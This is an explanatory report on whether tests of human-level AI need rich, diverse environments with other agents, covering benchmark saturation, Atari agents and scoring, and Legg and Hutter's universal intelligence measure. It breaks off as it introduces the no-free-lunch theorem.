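# Breadth as a criterion for human-level AI: varied environments with other agents, compared with narrow benchmarks

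## What breadth means, and the argument for requiring it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a machine "human-level" if it could match people across the range of things people do. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for some twenty years, but nobody regards them as human-level in this sense, because they can do nothing else. A system can therefore reach the top score on one kind of problem without any wider ability. Many researchers conclude that a test of human-level intelligence should put the system into environments that are rich, differ from one another and contain other agents. In this report, breadth means the combination of these three properties in a test. Generality is the corresponding property of a system, defined as how evenly it succeeds across kinds of task up to a given difficulty.

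An early statement of this position, *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* by Laird, Wray and colleagues, came out of a workshop at the University of Michigan in October 2008. They wrote that no single domain or task defines human-level intelligence. In their view, a human-level system needs to be competent at many kinds of problem and will rarely be optimal at any of them. Even within chess, they thought a competent system should be able to teach the game, comment on a match and make up variants, as well as play good moves.

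### From a puzzle to a negotiation

An environment is a world, real or simulated, that a system observes and acts in over time. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues) describes it as a collection of objects, which may include other intelligent systems, and the rules that govern their behaviour. A task is a goal set in an environment, with a way to score how well a system meets it. Specifying one without the other makes little sense. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two competitions for self-driving cars, one across a desert and a later one in city streets. Much of the engineering would carry over, but the change of surroundings meant rethinking the tasks.

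A narrow benchmark is a fixed set of tasks of one kind, with one format and one scoring rule. An example would be a thousand multiple-choice scheduling puzzles, each listing the free hours of four people and offering five meeting times, exactly one of which suits everybody. A few lines of code that compare the four lists would score 100%. Once several systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, which means that its scores no longer distinguish those systems from one another.

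A system that has to manage one person's real calendar for a year, instead of solving the puzzles, works in a rich environment. Richness is the amount of structure in a single environment, including its objects, rules, time scales and hidden information. Meetings move, a dull weekly call turns out to matter because a contract comes up for renewal in March, and the owner hates early starts but has never written that down. The code that compares lists is still useful, but it covers only a small part of the work. Developers already advertise systems for this kind of job. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists organising a calendar among the chores the model can take over.

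A system could still memorize that one calendar, so a more diverse test would give it the calendars of a hospital ward, a school, a film crew and a law firm. The ward can never fall below a minimum number of nurses, while the film crew's schedule depends on the weather. Diversity is how much the environments and tasks in a set differ from one another. It is separate from their number, since the thousand puzzles had almost no diversity.

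Laird and colleagues observed that the field lacked measures of the diversity of tasks and domains. Bieger and colleagues later sketched one. The evaluator describes each pairing of task and environment, X, by a list of numerical properties N(X), and defines the distance between two pairings as D(X, Y) = f(N(X), N(Y)), where f is any ordinary distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the properties might be the number of people, the share of meetings that recur and the days of notice before a change. A ward at (40, 0.9, 0.5) and a law firm at (12, 0.2, 10) are then 28 + 0.7 + 9.5 = 38.2 apart, mostly because of the number of people. If people are counted in tens, the distance falls to 13, mostly because of the difference in notice. The evaluator therefore has to decide which properties matter, and in what units to measure them, before the formula can give a useful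 measure of diversity.

In the last step, the colleagues respond to the system's proposals. One overstates how busy she is, and another gives way this week but expects a favour next week. Each is a co-player, meaning another agent, human or artificial, that acts in the same environment and affects the outcome. Whether a proposal is good now depends on what the colleagues want and what they expect the system to do, and they change their behaviour as they get to know the system.

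Richness, diversity and co-players can occur separately. Chess has a co-player but little richness or diversity. RoboCup, a football competition for robots, has teams of co-players with physical bodies. Adams and colleagues praised it for giving every contestant the same hardware in some of its leagues, but judged its modified game of football too narrow to be a benchmark for general intelligence.

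### The characteristics that Adams and colleagues require

The most explicit list of what a broad test should contain goes back to Laird and Wray's (2010) paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*. They outlined eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and derived from them twelve requirements for a cognitive architecture, the underlying machinery that a system uses for every task. Adams and colleagues adopted the eight characteristics with two changes. They required the environment to be open, so that an agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events, and they required objects to have an internal structure. The table gives their version, sorted by kind of breadth.

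| Characteristic | What it concerns | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| C1. A complex environment whose varied objects interact and have rich structure | Richness | Meetings, rooms, contracts and trains depend on one another |
| C2. A dynamic and open environment | Richness | New kinds of appointment turn up during the year |
| C3. Regularities that matter at several time scales | Richness | A daily commute, a weekly call, a yearly renewal |
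| C4. Other agents affect performance | Co-players | Colleagues bargain over times |
| C5. Tasks can be complex, diverse and new | Diversity | A ward rota one day, a film shoot the next |
| C6. Complex but limited interaction between agent, environment and tasks | Richness | The system sees only what people enter |
| C7. The agent has limited computing resources | The agent itself | An answer has to come before the slot fills |
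| C8. The agent exists for a long time, without restarts | The agent itself | It remembers last year's quarrel over the boardroom |

Four of the eight items on the list concern richness, and only one, C5, concerns diversity. A single elaborate world with other agents in it could satisfy nearly the whole list, and only C5 would rule out a system that had mastered that world and no other. Adams and colleagues warned of a similar danger with tasks, since a tester can easily pair an environment with a small set of tasks that suit that environment's limitations. To help testers invent more varied tasks, they listed fourteen areas of human competence, from perception to social interaction.

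Adams and colleagues call the characteristics "necessary (if not sufficient)" and expect them to rule out most narrow approaches at the outset. Their own proposed tests do not all satisfy every item on the list. In one, a system works through the school reading curriculum and takes the same exams as children. They concede that a reading exam is not directly a dynamic environment, and that its tasks are fixed, though new to the system. For a test of intelligence, it also matters whether the tasks are new to the people who built the system. Their proposed video-game contest addresses this by including held-out games, which the organisers keep from both the system and its developers until the competition.

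### The argument in premises

The case for breadth in this literature comes down to four steps.

1. A system can reach the top score on one task by a method that works only on that task.
2. People value human intelligence, and mean to credit a machine with it when they call the machine human-level, because it copes with situations that nobody prepared it for.
3. Methods that work on only one task fail when the tasks vary and neither the system nor its developers could prepare for them.
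4. Therefore only success across varied, unprepared situations is evidence of human-level intelligence.

The best evidence that one-task methods can win is historical. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Adams and colleagues note that it could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial human reprogramming. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It had learned much of its play from games against itself, but the finished system could play only Go. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a less obvious case because the questions ranged over every subject. But the format never changed, and Adams and colleagues held that moving Watson into insurance or call-centre work would have required significant reprogramming and newly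 scored data, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

None of this shows that every task has a narrow solution. Researchers once took chess for a hallmark of intelligence and learned otherwise only by building chess machines, so each task has to be checked separately. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was an attempt at a single test that a narrow system could not pass. Laird and colleagues rejected it because it is informal, imprecise and hard to replicate, and because it covers only some of the characteristics that people associate with intelligence. If someone found a task that only a general system could solve, the word "only" in the conclusion would be too strong.

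The claim that one-task methods fail under variety is also empirical, and it seems less certain. A developer could collect a thousand such methods and add a switch that picks the right one. That collection might do very well on a published list of tasks, so the word "unprepared" matters to the argument as much as the word "varied".

Experiments can't settle the premise about what people value. They can show how well humans cope with the unexpected, but not whether "human-level" ought to mean that. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field whom Adams and colleagues quote, held that real human-level AI would imply that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. Much paid work is routine, so someone using that standard could accept a system that does many familiar jobs but can't cope well with the unexpected. Nilsson himself, though, wanted developers to build general-purpose systems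 that could be taught, rather than a specialized system for each job.

Bieger and colleagues accept the case against single tasks but doubt that a wide set of tasks is enough. They treat performance as depending on the task, the system and the system's knowledge, and they want evaluators to track how performance changes as knowledge grows with training. Two systems can get the same scores on a hundred tasks even if one started with all the knowledge it needed and the other learned it along the way. Only the second has shown that it can deal with something new. They also consider it futile to look for one standard set of tests, because researchers disagree about what features adaptive systems should have and what purpose they should serve.

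### Training, evaluation and the human comparison

The argument is about how broadly a system should be tested before anyone credits it with human-level intelligence. How broadly it must be trained to reach that level is a separate question. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a post discussed on the Alignment Forum, contrasts the possibility that many environments would push a learning system towards general intelligence with the possibility that very few would. The main argument for the second view is the history of chess and similar tasks, where training produced systems that were good at the task and at nothing else. But a broad test could still be the right one even if broad training turned out to be unnecessary, and a system trained on many varied environments may still fail in a new one.

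Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, draw a related distinction between the generalisability of an agent built from a language model and the generality of the framework, or recipe, that developers use to build it. A generalisable agent performs consistently well across varied instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those that differ from its fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a ready-made model to a job). For example, an agent fine-tuned on one airline's website should be able to book a flight on another's. A general framework can produce a good household agent from household data and a good web agent from web data, but neither agent need be any use at the other's work. Similarly, DeepMind used one recipe for chess, shogi and Go in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, but trained a separate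 player for each game.

A definition of "human-level" must also specify which humans. *Is the Turing test Still Relevant*, a document from the US defence research agency DARPA, notes that human performance on any one task can span orders of magnitude. A system might match a typical adult on every task, or it might match the people who do each task for a living. The second standard is far higher, and no individual human meets it. Adams and colleagues shift between standards when they fault Deep Blue and Watson for lacking the common sense of a typical five-year-old, "let alone a fully educated adult professional".

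The environments in a test also need to be chosen with reference to humans. Adams and colleagues observe that human intelligence has strong general capability but is biased towards the class of environments in which it develops. People might therefore fail a test that drew on every conceivable environment. Adams and colleagues also note that describing that class formally and in detail remains largely an unsolved problem.

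### Two ways to saturate a benchmark

Deep Blue and AlphaGo were specialised systems, each designed or trained for one kind of task. After they beat human champions, such a win no longer distinguished one strong program from another. It was clear from how Deep Blue worked that its success at chess implied nothing about whether it could schedule meetings.

Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of original mathematics problems called FrontierMath, has since become saturated in another way. The collection comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each spending some weeks on research and compressing the result into a question that a computer can mark. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when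 Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and that Epoch AI's site suggested some of the problems might resist AI for decades. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports an intermediate score of 31%, or 15 of 48 problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

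The start and end of that rise are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Two of those are public, so 97.6% would be 40 right answers out of the remaining 41.

OpenAI also funded the benchmark and can see part of it, so its models' scores could reflect a leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while the other 20 were held out. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held-out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI could see, which is evidence against a leak in that case but does not settle the question for Astra.

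Even with those reservations, general-purpose models beat Tier 4, not a specialized system like Deep Blue. OpenAI presents Astra as one model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. The earlier leaders on Tier 4, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, were also general-purpose. At least one solution doesn't appear to rely on a trick either. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution came quite close to his own, as henry reports.

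This weakens the simplest argument for breadth, that a top score on a narrow benchmark is no evidence of general ability. That argument assumed that specialised systems get the top scores. How strongly a top score indicates general ability depends on the probability that a general system would achieve it divided by the probability that a specialised one would. For chess in 1997 this ratio was close to zero, because no general system could play at that level. If general-purpose models are now the most likely systems to finish a research-level mathematics test, the ratio may well be above one, and a top score on it is then some evidence of wider ability. Estimating the ratio would require scores from systems trained only for mathematics.

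A defender of breadth can reply that people know Astra is general-purpose because of what it does outside mathematics, and that a system that could do only mathematics might have scored the same 97.6%. The reply is right that a single score can't establish generality. But it leaves open whether several narrow scores together would reveal a system's generality, and we would need data to answer that.

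The limited data on Astra show an uneven system. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its performance varies much more within mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five AI systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra solved two and the other four systems solved none. An open problem in Lean is both harder than a Tier 4 question and in a different format, so the result can't show how much of the drop is due to difficulty and how much to format.

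## Fifty-seven Atari games: many tasks, with a separate specialist for each

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) made an early attempt to measure general competence with many tasks instead of one hard task. Their paper, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced software that connects a program to an emulated Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with over 500 games. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations that might come up in practice, and made by independent parties so that researchers could not shape a test to suit their own methods.

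In every game, the learning program, called an agent, receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and outputs one of 18 joystick actions. The software gives it each change in the game's score as a reward, and learning from such rewards by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The games are diverse, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures, but none is very rich, because the console has only 128 bytes of working memory. The test games all had a single-player mode, so there are hardly any other players besides scripted opponents.

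Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, drawn at random. The test games were new to the people who had designed the methods, but the agent played 5,000 practice rounds of each one before 500 scored rounds in which it learned nothing further. Even this limited separation was useful, because it showed that one method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

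### From DQN to Agent57

The best-known result on this platform came from DeepMind in February 2015, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, reported how an agent called DQN, short for deep Q-network, played 49 games. Its neural network takes in the four latest screens and outputs a number for each available action. The number estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ of 0.99 per step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one so that it keeps finding new situations. It stores what happens and repeatedly draws stored moments at random. For each of them it compares its estimate with

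r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Training adjusts the network to shrink the difference. In Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall.

Scores in different games are on different scales, so Mnih and colleagues converted each one into a human-normalised score:

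100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

The random score comes from pressing buttons at random. The human score comes from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. Researchers still use these reference values. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for 26 games, including Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the tester scores 30.5. An agent that scores 59.3 in Breakout gets 100 × (59.3 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 200.

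DQN scored at least 75, the level that Mnih and colleagues considered comparable to the tester, on 29 of 49 games. It needed about 38 days of play per game, about 450 times as long as the tester practiced. It did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game that requires long-term planning.

Five years later, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, reported the first agent to beat the tester on all 57 games of what had become the standard set. Among the last few games, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye were hard because hundreds of actions may pass before the first reward, so an agent has to explore without any sign of progress. Skiing was hard because the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run. An earlier agent, R2D2, could beat the tester at Skiing with γ set very close to 1, but the same setting made its learning unstable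 across the other games. Agent57 trains a family of 32 strategies, each with its own γ and its own bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller chooses among them according to the scores they earn in the current game.

Agent57 passed the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames each, but Skiing took 78 billion, about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) cut the requirement to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Other researchers have limited practice to 400,000 frames, just under two hours, on a set of 26 games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) collects results for that set, and the best method, EfficientZeroV2, has a median human-normalised score of 128.6. Agents can now learn a typical Atari game from about as much practice as the tester had, although people also bring prior knowledge to a game, as Bellemare and colleagues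 noted.

### One method, many networks

Mnih and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games, but they trained a separate network on each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Agent57 also starts afresh on each game, and its controller helps it specialise. DQN and Agent57 are therefore general methods that produce specialised systems, as AlphaZero was for board games. By contrast, one human tester played all 49 games in the DQN study.

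Fifty-seven Agent57 networks, with a switch to pick the right one, would be a collection of one-task methods. The collection would beat the tester on every game in the set, but it could not play a fifty-eighth competently until somebody trained another network. Agent57 is still better than Deep Blue, because it needs only practice and a score to learn a new game, whereas human engineers had to rebuild Deep Blue for a new problem. The Atari results are good evidence of a general ability to learn games of this kind, but poor evidence that any one trained system has a wide range of abilities.

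### Objections to the human reference

How an agent compares with humans depends greatly on which human sets the standard. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and warned that they weren't offering an accurate human benchmark. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the beginner averaged 156 points and their best learning agent averaged 665, about four times as much. The professional tester later averaged 42,055, so the same agent's score was less than 2% of the tester's.

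Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that the tester was also a weak standard. They found world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester gets 100, the median record was about 4,400. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, had a median of about 200 on that scale, but only 4.2 when they set the records to 100. Agent57 came closer to the records but did not match all of them. In the scores reported in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), it beat the record on three of the ten games from Alien to Berzerk. In Asteroids it scored about 151,000 against a record of 10.5 million.

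These comparisons are a good reason not to call the agents superhuman at Atari in general. They matter less for judging breadth, because world records reflect the best player of each game, and a person can be generally intelligent without holding all 58. A single tester with a little practice at many games is closer to what "human-level" should mean here, although one person with two hours of practice is a small sample.

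Some of the scores were also easy to inflate. Most evaluations stopped a game after 5 or 30 minutes, while the record holders had played for hours. In Atlantis a good agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives it about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Since the emulator always responds identically to the same actions, an agent could also memorise a sequence of button presses. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how far evaluation methods had diverged and recommended that the emulator sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, which breaks a memorised sequence. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the recommended rules, its median on the world-record scale fell from 4.2 to 2.6.

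### Mean, median and minimum

Even with a fair human reference, evaluators have to combine dozens of scores into a verdict. Suppose system A gets human-normalised scores of 1000, 50, 20 and 10 on four games, while system B gets 110, 105, 100 and 100. A is far better than the human at one game but well below on the rest, while B matches or slightly beats the human at all four. A has a much higher mean, but B has a higher median and minimum.

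The table adds two real agents from the comparison by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues. MuZero is a DeepMind agent that plans using a learned model of the game. The capped mean counts scores above 100 as 100 and scores below 0 as 0.

| | Mean | Median | Minimum | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 270 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| System B | 103.75 | 102.5 | 100 | 100 |
| MuZero | 5,662 | 2,382 | about 0 | 89.9 |
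| Agent57 | 4,766 | 1,933 | above 100 | 100 |

MuZero has a higher mean and median score than Agent57, but it beat the tester on only 51 of the 57 games, and in Venture it did no better than random play. The median exposed system A's weakness because A did badly on most of its games. It does not show MuZero's failures because they are few, and the median does not depend on how bad the scores in the lower half are.

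Another problem with the mean is that some games leave much more room than others to improve on the tester's score. MuZero scored 27,469 in Beam Rider, a shooting game, but a perfect run in Skiing would score only about 108 because the tester was already close to the optimum. The mean therefore depends mostly on the games where the tester did badly compared with what is possible.

The minimum is the strictest measure of breadth, but a single faulty game or an unusually strong human score can decide it. The capped mean is steadier, but it is 90 both for a system that scores 90 on every game and for one that scores 100 on nine games in ten and 0 on the tenth. (AI GameStore, a later test, uses the geometric mean, which low scores reduce more than they reduce an ordinary mean.) Bellemare and colleagues had proposed showing the whole distribution: the share of games on which an agent reaches each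 possible score. This keeps the failures visible but doesn't give a single number for ranking agents.

### One network, new levels, unseen games

The most direct way to turn a general method into a general agent is to train one network on all the tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) did this with Gato, a DeepMind network that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converts text, images, joint movements and button presses into one sequence of numbered units and predicts the next unit, as a language model predicts the next word. It learned most of its control tasks by imitating recordings of specialised agents. A recorded demonstration at the start of each test helps it identify the task.

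With a single set of weights, Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games, and at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The specialists that supplied the Atari recordings outperformed it. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, so training Gato on other tasks as well seems to have lowered its Atari scores considerably at this size. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger network to do better.

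The loss in performance from sharing a network can be smaller. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports a median of 37.7 for one agent on the 26-game set, against 42.5 for STORM, which trains a separate agent for each game. Both are far below the 128.6 of EfficientZeroV2, which also trains separately.

Gato showed that one network can perform many tasks, but it provided much less evidence about learning new ones. Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from a smaller version's training, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped most on two tasks, balancing a pole and assembling parts with a simulated arm. It didn't help on Boxing, the withheld Atari game, where a network trained from random weights seemed to do better. The researchers suspected that Boxing looks too unlike the other games for the earlier training to help.

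An agent may not have learned even the one game it was trained on. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) asked whether Atari agents learn a skill or roughly memorise a route through screens that hardly change. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on others. In most games, agents did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented the levels in a fixed order, as Atari games roughly do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress", but almost nothing they had learned worked when the order was random.

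Procgen tests whether an agent's skill carries over to new levels of a game, which Atari scores don't measure. But the new levels have the same rules and goal. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) follows the standard protocol of training a separate agent for each Procgen game, so each agent is still a specialist. XLand, a later DeepMind project, trained a single agent across many generated worlds.

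*General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) proposed a stricter test the same year that Mnih and colleagues published their results on 49 games. Organisers would draw a diverse set of games from the whole history of video games and announce none in advance, so developers could not prepare a specialist for each. The system would get only the picture and sound that a human player gets, and would act through simulated versions of the same controls. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggested starting with games for young children, because a test that every system fails gives researchers no guidance. They also warned against making the contests too easy to specialise for, as had happened with chess.

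Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. AI GameStore has since tried something similar with current models. Under the suggested pass mark, a system would count as human-level if its average rank across the games was better than that of half the human players. But among ten players, a system that comes first in three games and last in the fourth has an average rank of 3.25, and would pass despite failing one game completely.

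## The universal intelligence test: every computable environment

The Atari set and Lehman and Miikkulainen's proposed contest both depend on somebody's choice of games. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove that choice by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and reduced what those definitions shared to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They saw this flexibility as one of the most important differences between people and many AI systems of the time. They wrote that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would not.

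### The formula

As in the Atari experiments, an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, but here each reward is a number from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. The rewards also define the task, so the same coins with a different reward rule count as a different environment.

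The agent is written π and the environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that even an endless interaction has a finite total. E is the set of all computable environments that meet this condition. The universal intelligence of the agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every μ in E. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

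The test has to weight environments unequally, because infinitely many equal weights would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted the test to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values.

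*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A simple explanation may be the best guess about an unknown environment, but it doesn't seem to follow that success in simple environments is better evidence of intelligence than success in complicated ones.

### How a specialist can win

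Suppose only three environments existed, with K = 2, 5 and 10, and so weights of 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1024. A system that earns the full reward in only the first environment scores 0.25. A system that earns the full reward in only the other two scores 1/32 + 1/1024, or about 0.032. The specialist in the simplest environment therefore scores almost eight times as high as the broader system.

Broader systems do better when the environments are numerous or similar in complexity. Together, 256 environments of 10 bits carry the same weight as one of 2 bits, and the full sum can include that many. But the formula doesn't measure how much the environments differ from one another, so 256 minor variations on one puzzle could count for as much as 256 unrelated problems of the same complexity.

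Legg and Hutter used Deep Blue to show that their formula gives specialised systems a low score. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. They compared Deep Blue with a basic learning agent that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten the agent picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess badly, but it has a higher Υ than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

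That ranking seems right, but Deep Blue scores low both because it is narrow and because chess is complicated. A program that could succeed only in the 2-bit environment would be just as narrow, but it would score 0.25.

The formula gives more convincing results when one agent can do everything another can and more. In one environment, an agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic agent can't learn this because its table doesn't connect one action with the next, but an agent with a longer memory can. In another, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over the first two turns, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 1/4. Only an agent that looks two steps ahead will climb on purpose. Longer memory and lookahead each make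 the agent more flexible and generally raise its Υ.

AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it exactly. A system could also, in principle, get a high score by using an impossibly large table of precomputed answers. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only that a system works well in a wide range of environments. For them, a collection of one-task programs with a switch to choose between them would be intelligent if the collection were large enough.

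They did not know where people would fall on this scale. Much of the human brain is set up to process information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If people don't score high, a machine could match the human score without being able to do most of what people do. Υ would then be a poor definition of "human-level", even if it were a good definition of intelligence.

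### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter presented Υ as a definition and said that any practical test would have to estimate it from a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building one from the definition is not straightforward.

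The score also depends on the reference machine. In a programming language with a built-in command for chess, the game might take only 2 bits to describe, and Deep Blue would then score about 0.25. Switching to another language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K, the length of a program that translates between the two. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so even a few bits matter. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent systems, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to eliminate the problem.

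Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimated in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would carry about 95% of the total weight. They doubted that an agent solving every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

They also argued that complexity is an unreliable guide to difficulty. For example, an environment might be simple except for a very complicated part that an agent can reach only through one particular sequence of ten actions. The environment's shortest program is long because it has to describe that part. But an agent choosing at random between two actions at each step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting there, so most agents would find the environment easy.

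Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed several repairs. They excluded environments where the agent's actions don't affect its rewards by requiring that, from any point, at least two courses of action lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. In one example, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and the agent presses one of three buttons. It gets 1 for the button that matches the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is. An agent that always presses the first button therefore averages 0.5, while one that always presses the white ball's button averages 1.

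They also replaced K with a measure that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. A computer can calculate this measure if the number of steps is limited. The measure also gives less weight to environments that take hours to respond.

Their main proposal was an "anytime" test, which adapts the complexity of the environments to the system's level. Adapting should keep a handful of trivial environments from deciding the result. Some psychological tests also adapt to the person taking them. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. But an adaptive test works best for systems whose success declines steadily as complexity rises. If the test offers harder environments only after success in easier ones, the system that fails at 2 bits and succeeds at 5 and 10 will never reach the environments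 it can master.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted the environments to be diverse, meaning that different actions usually lead to very different situations, but they thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formalise.

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe the prototype that followed in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. Generating random environments and discarding the unsuitable ones would have taken a great deal of computation, or even been impossible, so they generated a class of environments that all meet the conditions by construction. This makes a test feasible, but it requires choosing a class of environments, a choice Legg and Hutter had tried to remove. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues call finding an unbiased class a major open problem.

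An earlier test, the C-test, gives a reason to take that problem seriously. It consisted of letter series graded by a computable measure of complexity, such as the easy series a, d, g, j, which continues with m. People's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then found that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the C-test could not be universal. Its precise measure of complexity did not make up for its single format. Randomly generated environments also rarely contain other agents, which led researchers to build tests from agents instead.

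### No free lunch

Some critics think the aim is misguided because generality is mathematically impossible. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem from 1997. According to the theorem, if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other.

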